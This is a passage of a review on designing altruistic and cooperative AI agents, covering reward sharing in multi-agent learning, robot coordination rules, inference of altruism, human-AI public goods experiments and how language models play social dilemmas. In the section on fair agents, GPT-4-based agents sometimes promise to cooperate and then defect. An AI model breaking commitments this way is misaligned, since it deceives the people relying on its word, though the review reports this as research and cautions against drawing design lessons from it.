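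Agents that counted only their own points did worst, but partial sharing worked better than full sharing. Agents that received 20% of their own points and 80% of the average of all six agents' points earned about 305 per episode, while those that received only the average earned about 230. The 20/80 mixture corresponds to an altruism weight of 0.4.

With full sharing, four agents typically learned to clean and only two to pick apples. The cleaners received so much from the pickers that they had little incentive to try picking. When each agent's own points counted for slightly more, the group settled on two cleaners and four pickers, which was more productive. Agents rewarded mainly for their two-member team's points scored almost as high, at about 299.

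When Radke and colleagues had 25 agents play repeated prisoner's dilemmas, full sharing caused no such problem and led to high cooperation. A little selfishness seems to help much more when agents have to work out a division of labour than when they only have to choose between cooperating and defecting.

### Counting proportional losses

A plain sum of payoffs doesn't depend on who takes the loss, so an agent with a weight of 1 would give up 1.5 of its last 2 units to raise a partner from 10 to 12. Xu and colleagues replace each payoff with its logarithm, which makes proportional changes count equally, so halving one member's payoff cancels out doubling another's. The same agent would then refuse, because its own payoff would fall by three quarters while its partner's rose by a fifth. Engineers first used this principle, called proportional fairness, to divide capacity in telecommunications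 networks.

The agent maximises the logarithm of its own payoff plus α times the summed logarithms of the others' payoffs. In a two-player dilemma, let T be the payoff for defecting against a cooperator, R the payoff for mutual cooperation and S the payoff for cooperating with a defector. If T is greater than R, mutual cooperation is stable when α is at least

(log T − log R)/(log R − log S).

With a plain sum, the threshold would be (T − R)/(R − S), or about 0.82 in the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 20, 11, 5 and 0. The logarithmic formula can't be used with those payoffs because zero has no logarithm, and Xu and colleagues assume that all payoffs are positive. Adding 1 to every payoff gives a logarithmic threshold of 0.23, and adding 10 gives 0.48. Apt and Schäfer prove that adding a constant doesn't change the plain-sum threshold. A designer who uses logarithms therefore has to decide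 how well off each agent, or its principal, was to begin with.

The logarithmic objective also makes an agent's decision depend on what others do. Suppose each player in the five-player game starts with 1, and the multiplier is again 3. The smallest weight at which a player contributes is then:

| Other players who contribute | Plain sum | Sum of logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.17 | 0.27 |
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
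| 2 | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 0.17 | 0.14 |

A lone contributor's payoff drops from 1 to 0.6, a 40% loss, while a player who joins four other contributors gets 3 instead of 3.4, a loss of about 12%. An agent with a weight of 0.2 would therefore contribute if at least one other player did, but not alone. It behaves rather like a conditional cooperator, although its objective contains no instruction to respond to others.

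This objective doesn't match any of the three definitions of altruism. In the small kitchen, it prevents the move that made the game group-centred but not individual-centred. The second flatmate to clean would halve their own payoff and lower the first cleaner's, mainly to benefit the one who isn't cleaning, so no weight up to 1 is enough to make them clean. In other games, a large proportional gain for one member can outweigh another's loss, and the total can fall. For example, an agent with a weight of 1 and a payoff of 10 would give up 3 to raise a partner's payoff from 1 to 2, which lowers the total from 11 to 9.

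Xu and colleagues tested the method on Cleanup with seven agents. At a weight of 1, agents trained on logarithms eventually collected about 120 apples per episode, versus about 40 for agents trained on the plain sum. Under the plain sum, only two agents learned to harvest, while the others cleaned or did nothing, and the Gini coefficient was close to 0.8 (0 means everyone has the same amount, and a value close to 1 means one member has nearly everything). With logarithms, all seven agents collected similar numbers of apples.

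Agents trained on the plain sum collected fewer apples because they failed to learn how to maximise it. Agents that did maximise the total would have collected at least 120, so the difference can't mean that the plain sum is the wrong aim for productivity. Logarithms seem to help because the training method divides each agent's reward signal by that agent's expected payoff, so the successes of agents that already harvest a lot have less influence on everyone else. Even so, when Xu and colleagues compared weights, 0.7 gave the best results and 1 gave the worst. This fits Radke and colleagues' finding that agents learn better when they remain partly self-interested.

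The evidence on fairness is more limited. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that apples grew back too quickly for seven agents to compete seriously over them, and that newer algorithms might do better with the plain sum. They also have no proof that their training method reaches an equilibrium.

The two Cleanup experiments also measure equality differently. Radke and colleagues count rewards after sharing, so full sharing is perfectly equal by definition, even if two agents pick all the apples. Xu and colleagues count the apples each agent actually collects, which is the better measure if the agents work for different principals who don't actually share rewards.

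### Hamilton's rule for robots

Robots that move through the same space can help each other by getting out of the way. *Hamilton's Rule for Enabling Altruism in Multi-Agent Systems* turns the biological rule into a limit on how each robot may move. A robot first works out the move that would best take it towards its own goal. It then checks that the progress it would lose is no greater than the progress its neighbours would gain, with each neighbour's gain multiplied by a number called relatedness. If the move fails this test, the robot adjusts it until it passes.

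The designer sets the relatedness between robots by giving each robot's task an importance. One robot's relatedness to a second is the importance of the second robot's task divided by the importance of its own. If the second robot's task is ten times as important, the first robot's relatedness to the second is 10, and the second's relatedness to the first is 0.1. Full brothers have a biological relatedness of one half in both directions, but two robots can't, because their two values always multiply to 1.

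In one simulation, two robots had to swap places and would have blocked each other if each had headed straight for its goal. Under the rule, two equally important robots moved around each other. When one was less important, it backed away from its goal to let the other pass, then took the longer route. In the five-player public goods game, an agent following the rule would contribute unless its own payoff was more than six times as important as each of the others'.

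If every robot follows the rule and their effects on each other are mutual, the rule guarantees that the team's total progress, weighted by importance, continues even when some robots have to retreat. The rule is therefore group-centred, and some members count for more than others. In a simulation of eight robots, one task had an importance of 1,000,000, another of 1,000 and the rest of 1. The other robots all changed their paths to avoid delaying the robot with the most important task.

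*Cooperative Risk-Aware Exploration in Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems Using Algorithmic Altruism* (Butler, Certório and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to teams of robots exploring dangerous places. Each robot plans a path that gathers information, avoids ground that others are covering and limits its own risk of damage. It also takes into account its teammates' payoffs, each multiplied by relatedness, which is here a ratio of the robots' values. In a team with two robots valued at 40 and two at 15, a lower-value robot counts a higher-value one's payoff about 2.7 times as much as its own.

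Butler and colleagues ran 50 trials in each of five configurations. The altruistic teams mapped the area about as well as selfish ones and stayed further apart, which reduced duplicated work. When robots had high or mixed values, altruism also lowered the total risk weighted by robot value, because lower-value robots took on more of the dangerous exploration. A trial with small wheeled robots confirmed that real machines can follow the plans.

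Their formula, however, counts a robot's value twice. It multiplies the robot's risk of damage by that value, then multiplies the robot's whole payoff by it again when adding up the team's total. Damage to a robot worth 40 therefore counts about seven times as much as the same damage to one worth 15. Information also counts for more when a valuable robot gathers it, although it is equally useful to the team whichever robot finds it. A designer who entered purchase prices as the values would protect the expensive robots more than their prices justify.

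Sending the cheap robots into danger is good resource management if one organisation owns the whole team, and it is a sacrifice for somebody only if the robots have different owners.

### Evolving concern from the group's results

Designers don't have to choose the form of concern themselves. In 2019, a team at the AI company DeepMind left the choice to a simulated form of natural selection. Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2019), in *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, used Cleanup and a second game called Harvest, in which apples grow back only where agents have left others nearby. Each agent had a policy network, which chose its actions, and a reward network, which gave it extra reward based on how well all the players were doing. Training worked as follows:

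1. The program drew five policy networks from a population of 50 and gave them all the same reward network.
2. The five agents played an episode, and each policy network learned from the agent's own points plus the extra reward.
3. Over many episodes, the program copied the policy networks that earned the most points for themselves.
4. It copied the reward networks whose groups earned the most points in total.

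Wang and colleagues compared this with agents that each had their own reward network, and with "assortative matchmaking", which put the agents that had recently been most cooperative in the same groups. The group's total points per episode were:

| Reward network | Groups | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Random | 0 | 400 |
| None | Assortative | About 0 | About 400 |
| Individual | Random | About 0 | Moderately above 400 |
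| Individual | Assortative | Very high | Very high |
| Shared | Random | As high as with assortative groups | As high as with assortative groups |

Cooperation succeeded here in groups whose policy networks were mixed at random. Strong altruism normally dies out in randomly formed groups, but all five members of each group had the same reward network, so assortment among reward networks was complete. A reward network that encouraged cleaning never had to compete with a selfish one in the same group. When each agent had its own reward network, random grouping created that competition, and the reward networks tended to evolve to be selfish.

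A shared reward network's success depends on its group's total reward, so this method serves group-centred altruism. One member's loss doesn't count against the network if the others gain more. Rewards tended to be less equal in Cleanup than in Harvest, even when the group did well.

The two games also produced different kinds of concern, which no single altruism weight would have reproduced. In Cleanup, agents only needed to find other agents' rewards rewarding. The networks that evolved in Harvest were more complex, and Wang and colleagues suggest that agents needed this complexity to keep others from picking too many apples.

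Two conditions make the method hard to use outside a simulation. Every agent could see exactly how much reward the others received, and the experimenters controlled all five members of each group. A company that supplies only one of the five can't give the others its reward network.

### Inferring concern from behaviour

Agents from different designers may have to infer each other's concern for others from behaviour. *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2026) studies when this is possible. In its model, an agent has intrinsic rewards, which are what it wants for itself, and an altruism level, which is the weight it gives to the average of the others' intrinsic rewards. An agent with a negative level is willing to accept a loss to itself to harm others.

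The same act can have different causes. A player that contributes in the five-player game may have an altruism weight above 1/6, or it may be selfish and get something worth more than 0.4 from contributing, such as good publicity. One way to find out is to move the player to a group whose members gain nothing from its contributions. A player motivated by concern for others will then stop contributing, while one that wants publicity will continue.

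Villin and Dimitrakakis prove this more generally for groups of n agents. If there are n + 1 agents and each appears in two groups whose members behave differently enough, an observer can identify every agent's altruism level exactly. The observer can also recover what each agent wants for itself, except for a constant that doesn't affect its choices.

They tested this on randomly generated three-player games, scaling the errors so that random guessing would score 1. With the same amount of data, their best method had an error of 0.024 when it observed several groups and 0.352 when it observed only one. Another method had an error of 0.059 from a single group, but it assumed that agents choose according to a particular formula, which the simulated agents did use. Human behaviour is unlikely to fit that formula as closely.

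In a second test, three slightly antisocial simulated chefs worked in pairs in a small kitchen. Villin and Dimitrakakis inferred what each chef wanted, then replaced one of them with an AI partner whose altruism level they could set. The remaining chef did almost as well with this partner as with one that knew the chef's true wishes, when the inference drew on all three pairings. With an existing method that learned from only one pair, raising the AI's altruism level didn't help the chef and sometimes left the chef worse off.

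The simulated chefs were easier to understand than people would be, since they knew what their colleagues wanted and had the same altruism level towards everyone. Even so, an AI partner designed to be kind could work against a chef because it misjudged what the chef wanted. Increasing its altruism weight only made it act more strongly on that mistake.

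## What happens when cooperative AI agents join people who may defect?

An altruism weight determines whether an agent contributes, but the people in its group still make their own choices. Suppose an agent that always contributes joins four people in the five-player game with a multiplier of 3. If all four defect, the agent gets −0.4 and each of them gets 0.6. They are better off than before the agent joined, but any of them would still lose 0.4 by contributing. Researchers have used simulations and paid experiments to test whether people in this position start to cooperate, and whether that depends on how the agent behaves.

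### Three policies for agents

Hintze and Adami simulated a population of 1,024 players, who stand for people. Each player has its own probability, initially 0.5, of contributing to a public goods game. Each generation, every player plays five games as the "focal" player with four neighbours, and only these games count towards its score. AI agents replace a fixed share of the neighbours. Players with higher scores have more offspring, which inherit their probability of contributing, with a 1% chance that it mutates to a random value. After 10,000 generations, Hintze and Adami traced the ancestry of a surviving player to see which behaviour selection had favoured. They ran the simulation 100 times for each condition and compared three policies for the agents.

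The first policy, which requires every agent to contribute, had no effect on the players because the private gain doesn't depend on how many others contribute. The players began to cooperate only when the multiplier was close to 5, as they did without agents.

Hintze and Adami conclude that adding cooperative agents isn't enough to change how people behave. But a policy of making agents cooperate can still make a group richer. If four agents contribute and one person defects, the person gets 2.4 and each agent's principal gets 1.4, for a total of 8. Five defectors would get nothing. A principal whose agent is the only contributor loses 0.4, but if at least two agents contribute, every principal does better than if everyone had defected. Each principal would gain another 0.4 by making its own agent defect, so somebody would have to enforce the policy.

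Under the second policy, each player decides how likely the agents around it are to contribute. Players evolved to defect and to make the agents contribute. Each contribution came out of the agent's payoff, so the player received a share of the benefit and lost nothing. This fits Hintze and Adami's example of a driver who can make other cars give way. But people usually control their own agents and bear the costs. If the agents' contributions came out of the players' payoffs, players would lose 0.4 on each one at a multiplier of 3, and would make the agents defect too.

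Only the third policy changed the players' behaviour. It makes each agent copy the focal player's choice to contribute or defect.

### How copying lowers the threshold

Let k be the number of neighbours, p the share of them that are copying agents, and m the number of other neighbours who contribute. If each contribution is 1, the focal player's payoff is:

- r(1 + pk + m)/(k + 1) − 1 for contributing;
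- rm/(k + 1) for defecting.

The m contributions from other neighbours add the same amount to both payoffs, so they make no difference to the choice. Contributing is at least as good as defecting when r(1 + pk)/(k + 1) ≥ 1, or

r ≥ (k + 1)/(pk + 1).

With four neighbours and a multiplier of 3, the condition is 3(1 + 4p) ≥ 5, so p must be at least 1/6, the same as the assortment threshold for this game. Copying creates assortment because it makes a contributor's neighbours more likely to contribute than a defector's. The difference in probability is exactly p.

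| Copying agents among four neighbours | Multiplier at which contributing pays | Gain from contributing when r = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | −0.4 |
| 1 | 2.5 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 1.67 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 1.25 | 1.4 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 |

The simulations matched the formula. In the five-player game, a single copying neighbour is enough to make a selfish player contribute.

Hintze and Adami point out that their agents copy perfectly, which real ones wouldn't. But with a multiplier of 3, one copying agent would still be enough if it did the opposite of what the player did in up to one game in six.

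The model also has each agent respond to just one player. That is harder to arrange in a group with several people, because an agent can't copy a contributor and a defector at once. Suppose instead that each agent contributes the average of what the people in its group contribute. The average contribution is then the same as it would be without the agents, so the people are in effect playing a smaller public goods game among themselves with the same multiplier. A person gains by contributing only if the multiplier is larger than the number of people. In a group of five with a multiplier of 3, having one agent reduces the loss from contributing from 0.4 to 0.25. With two agents, a contributor breaks even, and with three, a contributor gains 0.5. So in this group, shared agents have to outnumber people before a person gains by contributing.

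### Helping everyone or only cooperators

*Discriminatory or Samaritan* (Booker, Miranda and colleagues, 2023) describes a model in which "Samaritan" AI agents, which help everyone, do better than "Discriminatory" ones, which help only cooperators. People and AI agents meet in pairs, and a cooperator gives up an amount c so that its partner gains b. Discriminatory agents recognise cooperators without error, so in practice they copy whichever person they meet.

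People in this model sometimes copy the behaviour of another member of the population. They do so with probability 1/(1 + e<sup>−βd</sup>), where d is the other's payoff minus their own, and β measures how much people care about the difference. When β is 0, they copy half the time regardless of payoffs. When β is large, they copy almost only those who earn more.

The main difference from Hintze and Adami's model is that people can copy AI agents, whereas players in that model inherit their behaviour only from other players. A defector who copies a Samaritan agent loses c, but when β is small, people often copy it anyway. Discriminatory agents only do what their partner already does, so they set no example. They help by making cooperation more profitable.

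In a large population where anyone can meet anyone, the model's equations imply that all the people end up cooperating if the share of AI agents exceeds:

- 1 − e<sup>−βc</sup> for Samaritan agents;
- c/b for discriminatory agents, provided that some people cooperate at the start.

The Samaritan formula follows from Booker and colleagues' full equation, because their own simplified version contains an algebraic slip. With a cost of 1 and a benefit of 2, the required shares are:

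| β | Samaritan agents | Discriminatory agents |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10% | 50% |
| 1 | 63% | 50% |
| 5 | 99% | 50% |

Fewer Samaritan agents than discriminatory agents are therefore needed when β is below about 0.7, and the reverse is true above it. Booker and colleagues found the same pattern in their calculations for a population of 100 people. They describe a society with a low β as slow-moving, with people cautious about changing their behaviour, and one with a high β as fast-moving.

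The proportion of agents also matters. If only 30% of the population are agents and β is 1, Samaritan agents keep about a quarter of the people cooperating, but discriminatory agents have no lasting effect because cooperating still gives people no advantage over defecting.

Under both models, people have no selfish reason to cooperate with agents that help everyone. The models differ on whether people would imitate a machine that earns less than they do, which is an empirical question. Unconditional agents might also influence people through reputation, which both models leave out. In *Artificial Agents Mitigate the Punishment Dilemma of Indirect Reciprocity*, people use reputation to decide whom to help, and a single agent with a fixed strategy promotes cooperation by helping them agree on when refusing to help is justified. Adding more agents isn't always better. In *On the optimal integration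 of intelligent agents into network systems*, Fu, Chen and Christakis (2026) place agents at random in a social network and find that an intermediate share of agents promotes cooperation best.

### One bot among three people

*Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation* (Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut, 2026) reports the most direct test of unconditional agents in a public goods game. Its 236 participants played ten rounds in groups of three people and one bot. Each player received 100 tokens per round and could contribute any number to the group. Contributions were multiplied by 1.5 and split equally among all four players. Some bots always contributed everything, some contributed nothing, and some matched the group's average from the previous round. Mutzner and colleagues told 122 participants that the fourth player was an AI and the other 114 that it was human. After each round,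 participants saw the group's total but not who had contributed what.

On average, participants contributed 40 to 50 tokens at first and 30 to 40 by the end, whichever bot they had. After adjusting for earlier contributions, those with a free-riding bot gave 1.1 tokens more than those with a fully cooperative bot, and those with a matching bot gave 2.8 tokens fewer. Neither difference was statistically significant. This is consistent with Hintze and Adami's finding that agents that always contribute don't change the behaviour of the people around them.

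The matching bot gave participants only a weak incentive to contribute, which may explain why it did less well than Hintze and Adami's model might seem to imply. It shared its group with three people, and the multiplier was only 1.5. A participant who contributed one token got 0.375 back immediately and at most another 0.125 from the bot's matching in later rounds, so they still lost at least half a token. Nobody told participants the bot's strategy either, so they had to work it out from the group totals.

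Telling participants that the fourth player was an AI made no detectable difference to their contributions. The two conditions differed by 0.4 tokens (90% confidence interval −3.75 to 2.95), and Mutzner and colleagues concluded that any effect was smaller than 5 tokens. Their analysis doesn't account for members of the same group influencing each other, so the true margin of error is probably wider. The difference was still not significant without the 44 of 236 participants who doubted what they had been told about their group.

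The label may matter more when people can see what the AI does. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* compares 600 people in Japan with 604 in the United States, who each played a single game with one partner. Americans cooperated less with an AI than with a human, but people in Japan cooperated equally with both. Mutzner and colleagues suggest that showing people only group totals hid the AI's behaviour, and that having two other people in the group may also have helped.

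Bots can have a much larger effect if they change who interacts with whom. In *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups*, 1,024 people in 64 networks played a public goods game, and some networks also contained bots. When the bots intervened in people's choice of partners, cooperation rose from 60.4% to 79.4%. These bots were designed to increase assortment by helping cooperators form clusters, and they worked better than bots that played tit-for-tat.

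### Selfish, cooperative and fair agents

Bots that only choose a number of tokens can't explain themselves or make promises, but language models can. In *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) had 1,152 students in three Chinese cities play ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma, with a new partner each round. Both partners sent two messages before each choice. Some students played with other students, and the rest with agents based on the language model GPT-4.

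The agents had one of three personas. Selfish agents pursued only their own payoff, while cooperative agents tried to maximise the joint payoff. Fair agents pursued both, with slightly more weight on their own. The instructions didn't tell any of them to cooperate or defect. Half the students knew whether their partners were people or machines, and the main results come from that half, with 144 students in each condition.

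Wang and colleagues compared how often students cooperated with agents and with other students:

| Partner | Difference from human partners, in standard deviations | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Fair agent | −0.11 | No |
| Cooperative agent | −0.52 | Yes |
| Selfish agent | −0.97 | Yes |

People tend to cooperate less with machines than with other people, a gap known as the machine penalty. Fair agents removed most or all of it, although with samples of this size, a gap of about a third of a standard deviation could remain. Cooperative agents almost always kept their promises, yet students cooperated with them much less than with other students.

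Payoffs alone don't explain these results. Both partners chose at the same time and wouldn't knowingly meet again, so a student who wanted only to earn points should have defected against all three kinds of agent. The best predictor of whether students cooperated was how many other students they thought were cooperating. Those who played with fair agents gave the highest estimates, while those who played with cooperative agents were split over whether others would exploit the agents or return their help. The models of Hintze and Adami and of Booker and colleagues don't include such beliefs.

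Fair agents sometimes agreed to cooperate and then defected, usually to avoid a risk or an unequal outcome. Across all the agents, students cooperated most with those that occasionally broke promises. The personas also differed in many other ways, including what they wrote in their messages, so this result doesn't show that designers should make agents break promises. Wang and colleagues describe these findings as correlational. An agent that warned its partner it would cooperate only if it expected cooperation in return might do just as well without deceiving anyone, but the experiment didn't include one.

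### People who program their own agents

People who delegate a decision to an agent have to choose its strategy in advance. *Humans program artificial delegates to accurately solve collective-risk dilemmas but lack precision* (Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues, 2025) studied this with 460 people in 115 groups of four. Each person started with 40 coins and could contribute up to 4 in each of ten rounds. If the group contributed at least 80 coins in total, everyone kept what they had left. If not, they had a 50% chance of losing it.

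Some participants made their own choices in every round. Others programmed an agent, setting how much it would contribute based on what the rest of the group had contributed in the previous round. They could also set a point at which it switched to a second strategy. Nobody could change an agent during the game, but afterwards the researchers announced a surprise second game in which participants could reprogram their agents.

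Only 16 of the 284 people who delegated gave their agent a fixed contribution. The others made its behaviour depend on what the group did. People who have to pay for their own agents therefore seem to prefer conditional cooperators. Few in this experiment chose either of the simple strategies in Hintze and Adami's first two policies.

Delegation made groups more generous in one version of the game but didn't make them more successful. When the only possible contributions were 0, 2 or 4, groups with agents contributed significantly more than groups without them in both games. Those with agents averaged about 92 coins in the first game, 12 more than the target, and about 80 in the second. When contributions of 1 and 3 were also possible, the two kinds of group contributed similar amounts, but 91% of groups without agents reached the target, compared with roughly half of those with agents.

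Many groups can fail even when the average is close to 80, because some groups contribute too much and others fall just short. A group does especially badly when it just misses the target. If each member contributes 20 coins, the group reaches the target and everyone keeps 20. If each contributes 19, everyone has a 50% chance of keeping 21 coins, or 10.5 on average. They would have done better to contribute nothing and take a 50% chance of keeping all 40. People playing for themselves could correct a shortfall in the last few rounds, but an agent could do this only if its owner had planned for it.

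People who delegated to agents learned from failure. Groups with agents that missed the target in the first game increased their contributions in the second much more than successful groups did. Groups without agents tended to contribute less in the second game if they had failed in the first. Terrucha and colleagues suggest that delegation could help preserve public goods when the game is repeated many times, provided that people learn to adjust their agents.

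Delegation had better results in an earlier experiment, *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma*, where it increased both cooperation and success. In that game, groups that missed the target had a 90% risk of losing everything. Contributing nothing was then worth only 4 coins on average, so groups had a much stronger reason to reach the target. The benefit was smaller in groups that mixed people with agents.

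Even successful delegation may be unpopular. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review of research on people and AI, reports that most participants in delegation experiments said afterwards that they would rather play for themselves. The review suggests unequal earnings may be the reason. Terrucha and colleagues also found more inequality within groups that used agents, regardless of which contributions were possible.

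### Knowing that others may use AI

AI can affect cooperation even when no agent takes part in the game. In *Cooperation and Coordination When Others May Use AI*, Atella-Suri and Kube (2026) recruited 241 people in Bonn for a one-off public goods game in groups of four. Each person had 20 tokens, and every token contributed paid 0.4 to each member of the group. The main comparison was among the 161 who weren't allowed to consult AI. About half knew that the ban applied to everyone in their group, and the others knew that some members might be using AI.

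Those in the first condition contributed 9.53 tokens on average, and those in the second contributed 7.39, a drop of about 22%, or about 0.3 standard deviations. (The paper gives 29%, which is the difference as a percentage of the lower figure.) The evidence for this effect isn't very strong, with a p-value of 0.042 in a one-sided test for a decrease, which Atella-Suri and Kube had predicted.

In a second game, each person chose how many of 20 hours to put into a joint project, and the group's return depended on whoever put in the fewest. The average fell from 12.62 hours to 10.4 when AI use was possible. Atella-Suri and Kube had predicted that this possibility would help people coordinate, because a group does best if everyone puts in all 20 hours, and they thought people would trust AI-assisted players to realise this.

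In the public goods game, people who thought others might be using AI didn't expect them to contribute significantly less. But they thought others would consider a lower contribution appropriate (6.61 tokens instead of 8.64), and they felt less close to their group members. The share of conditional cooperators stayed about the same, at 73% without AI and 80% with it, but people who knew others might use AI responded less strongly to other people's contributions.

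This last result is a problem for any plan to use copying agents to encourage cooperation. In Hintze and Adami's model, replacing more neighbours with copying agents always strengthens a player's reason to contribute. If the presence of AI also makes people feel less obliged to contribute, some of that benefit could disappear. The size of the loss might depend on what people think the AI will do, which would be hard for them to guess. When Atella-Suri and Kube asked two AI models for advice on the public goods game 100 times each, ChatGPT 5.3 Instant recommended contributing nothing 95 times. Gemini 3 Fast recommended contributing nothing 43 times and everything 54 times.

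## What do language-model agents do when defection pays?

Language models can play these games without human players. Researchers describe the rules in a prompt, and each copy of a model replies with its move. The results range from almost constant defection to almost constant cooperation, depending on the model, the wording of the prompt and the other players.

The experiments also measure different things. Many report a cooperation rate, which can rise without making anyone better off, as in the power cut. Others report group welfare, the total payoff. To measure sacrifice, an experiment has to show that the agent lost by its action, and few do. One exception is *The Emergence of Altruism in Large-Language-Model Agents Society* (2025), which simulates agents moving around a map. It counts a move as altruistic only if the move raises the whole system's utility without raising the agent's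 own. The models split into an egoistic type and an altruistic type, and rewording the prompt didn't change a model's type.

### Reasoning models and free-riding

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven copies of one model play 15 rounds of a public goods game. In each round, an agent received 20 tokens to contribute or keep, and 20 more to spend on sanctions or keep. It also chose between two institutions, each with its own pool and a multiplier of 1.6. Members of one institution could reward each other, or pay 1 token to take 3 from another member. If all seven joined the same institution, a contributor lost 0.77 of every token it put in, so an agent earned more by defecting unless others punished it.

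The prompts explained the rules but gave the agents no goal. Reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, mostly contributed less than conventional ones:

| Model | Average contribution (of 20) | Contributions of 5 or less | Payoff per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 0% | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 0% | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% | 45.7 |
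| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 48.1 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 12.6 | 30% | 37.0 |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 0% | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, low reasoning | 9.3 | 7% | 43.7 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% | 43.5 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% | 39.8 |

Contributions measure cooperation and payoffs measure welfare, and the two don't always rise together. If nobody punishes, agents that contribute x tokens each earn 40 + 0.6x on average. By that formula, o3-mini with high reasoning should have earned about 47.5, but it got 37, less than the 40 it would have had if nobody had contributed or punished. Rewards only move tokens between agents, so punishment must have destroyed the difference.

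It isn't clear that reasoning itself caused the free-riding. All the reasoning models came from OpenAI, and o3-mini contributed more when it reasoned for longer. The figures for o1-preview and for o3-mini with high reasoning each come from a single run.

Newer models don't follow a simple trend either. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models from seven developers. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6, and a model's developer predicted its rate better than its size or reasoning ability did. Affonso reports that cooperation among OpenAI's models fell from 50.3% to 1.5% over successive generations, but the final figure is for GPT-5 Nano, the smallest GPT-5 model. The larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4% of the time.

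A player in a repeated game may cooperate only because it expects its partner to cooperate in return. The last round is a better test of sacrifice, since the partner has no later round in which to reciprocate. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in 57% of last rounds. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through the ninth round but never in the tenth, which was the last.

Whether reasoning models cooperate can also depend strongly on how their partners behave. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026), Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Gemini 3 and GPT 5.2 cooperated about 91% of the time with generous partners and 18% with extortionate ones.

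What a model is told about its partner can affect how much it cooperates, though the effect is fragile. In *The AI in the Mirror*, Long and Teplica (2025) told GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 that each was playing a public goods game against itself. Both contributed about 3 points more out of 10, even when instructed to maximise their own payoffs. When Long and Teplica reworded the prompts and stopped repeating the rules and asking for reasons, the increase shrank to between 0.1 and 0.5 points.

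Real similarity between models may matter more. *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (Potter, Eisape and colleagues, 2026) tested all 276 pairings of 23 openly available models. Pairs with more similar internal representations of text did better in cooperative games, including a public goods game scored by how much money each player ended with.

### Strategies written in advance

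Instead of choosing one move at a time, a model can write a complete strategy that its developer inspects before use. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to do this for a prisoner's dilemma lasting 1,000 rounds. In each round, two cooperators got 3 each and two defectors 1 each, while a defector facing a cooperator got 5 and left it with nothing. Each model wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies for each style of prompt. With the basic prompt, GPT-4o's strategies earned these average payoffs per round:

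| Strategy | Against aggressive strategies | Against cooperative strategies |
|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 1.81 | 2.09 |
| Cooperative | 1.55 | 3.00 |

Defecting scores higher in any single round, but over a whole match the choice between cooperative and aggressive strategies is a stag hunt. A cooperative strategy scores 0.26 less than an aggressive one against an aggressive partner, but 0.91 more against a cooperative partner. Most of the cooperative strategies resembled tit-for-tat, so an aggressive player couldn't exploit them for long. After GPT-4o criticised and revised its strategies, the cooperative ones outscored the aggressive ones against both kinds of partner, by 2.53 to 2.20 against aggressive partners and 2.99 to 2.57 against cooperative ones.

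Willis and colleagues also simulated populations in which players with high payoffs gradually replaced the others. The payoffs above imply that in a large population, cooperative strategies written with the basic prompt can persist only if they are already common. The revised cooperative strategies could replace aggressive ones. Cooperation here raises the agents' own payoffs in the long run, so the experiment measures how well cooperation succeeds, not the agents' willingness to make sacrifices.

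Success with one partner may not carry over to large groups, where tit-for-tat is harder to use because an agent can't respond to each player separately. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026), Willis and others later asked models for "Collective" or "Selfish" strategies for groups of hundreds. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) reports that when agents in one of these games copied whoever earned more, larger groups ended up selfish, with low earnings.

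### Fixed cooperators

Hintze and Adami's simulated players ignored agents that always contributed, and Mutzner and colleagues found no clear response among people. Language models do seem to respond. In *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran 108 public goods games, each with ten agents, ten rounds and a multiplier of 3. In each game, zero, one or two of the agents were programs that always contributed everything, and the rest were copies of GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash or DeepSeek-V3.

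The models typically started by contributing about 55% of their wealth. Hu and colleagues estimate that this share fell by about 3 percentage points per round without fixed cooperators, hardly changed with one, and rose by about 1 point per round with two.

Hu and colleagues then put each agent in a one-off game with nine strangers to see whether the models had changed or merely complied. Overall, agents that had played with fixed cooperators contributed no more than the others. GPT-4.1 was an exception, but only after playing with two fixed cooperators in a game where everyone could see individual contributions. Hu and colleagues conclude that the models had complied without adopting a cooperative norm. But playing a game doesn't alter a model's trained parameters, and each agent took only a summary of its beliefs into the new game. The test shows that this summary had little effect, which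 is much less surprising than a person forgetting a norm.

Hu and colleagues also argue that fixed cooperators made the models more inclined to free-ride. With two fixed cooperators, the models underestimated the others' contributions by about 5 percentage points, and contributed about 4 points less than they expected others to. Much of the gap between the models' contributions and their co-players' arises because the fixed cooperators raise the co-players' average. If eight models contribute 60% each and two fixed cooperators contribute 100%, each model's co-players contribute 69% on average, so the models fall 9 points short even if their willingness to contribute hasn't changed.

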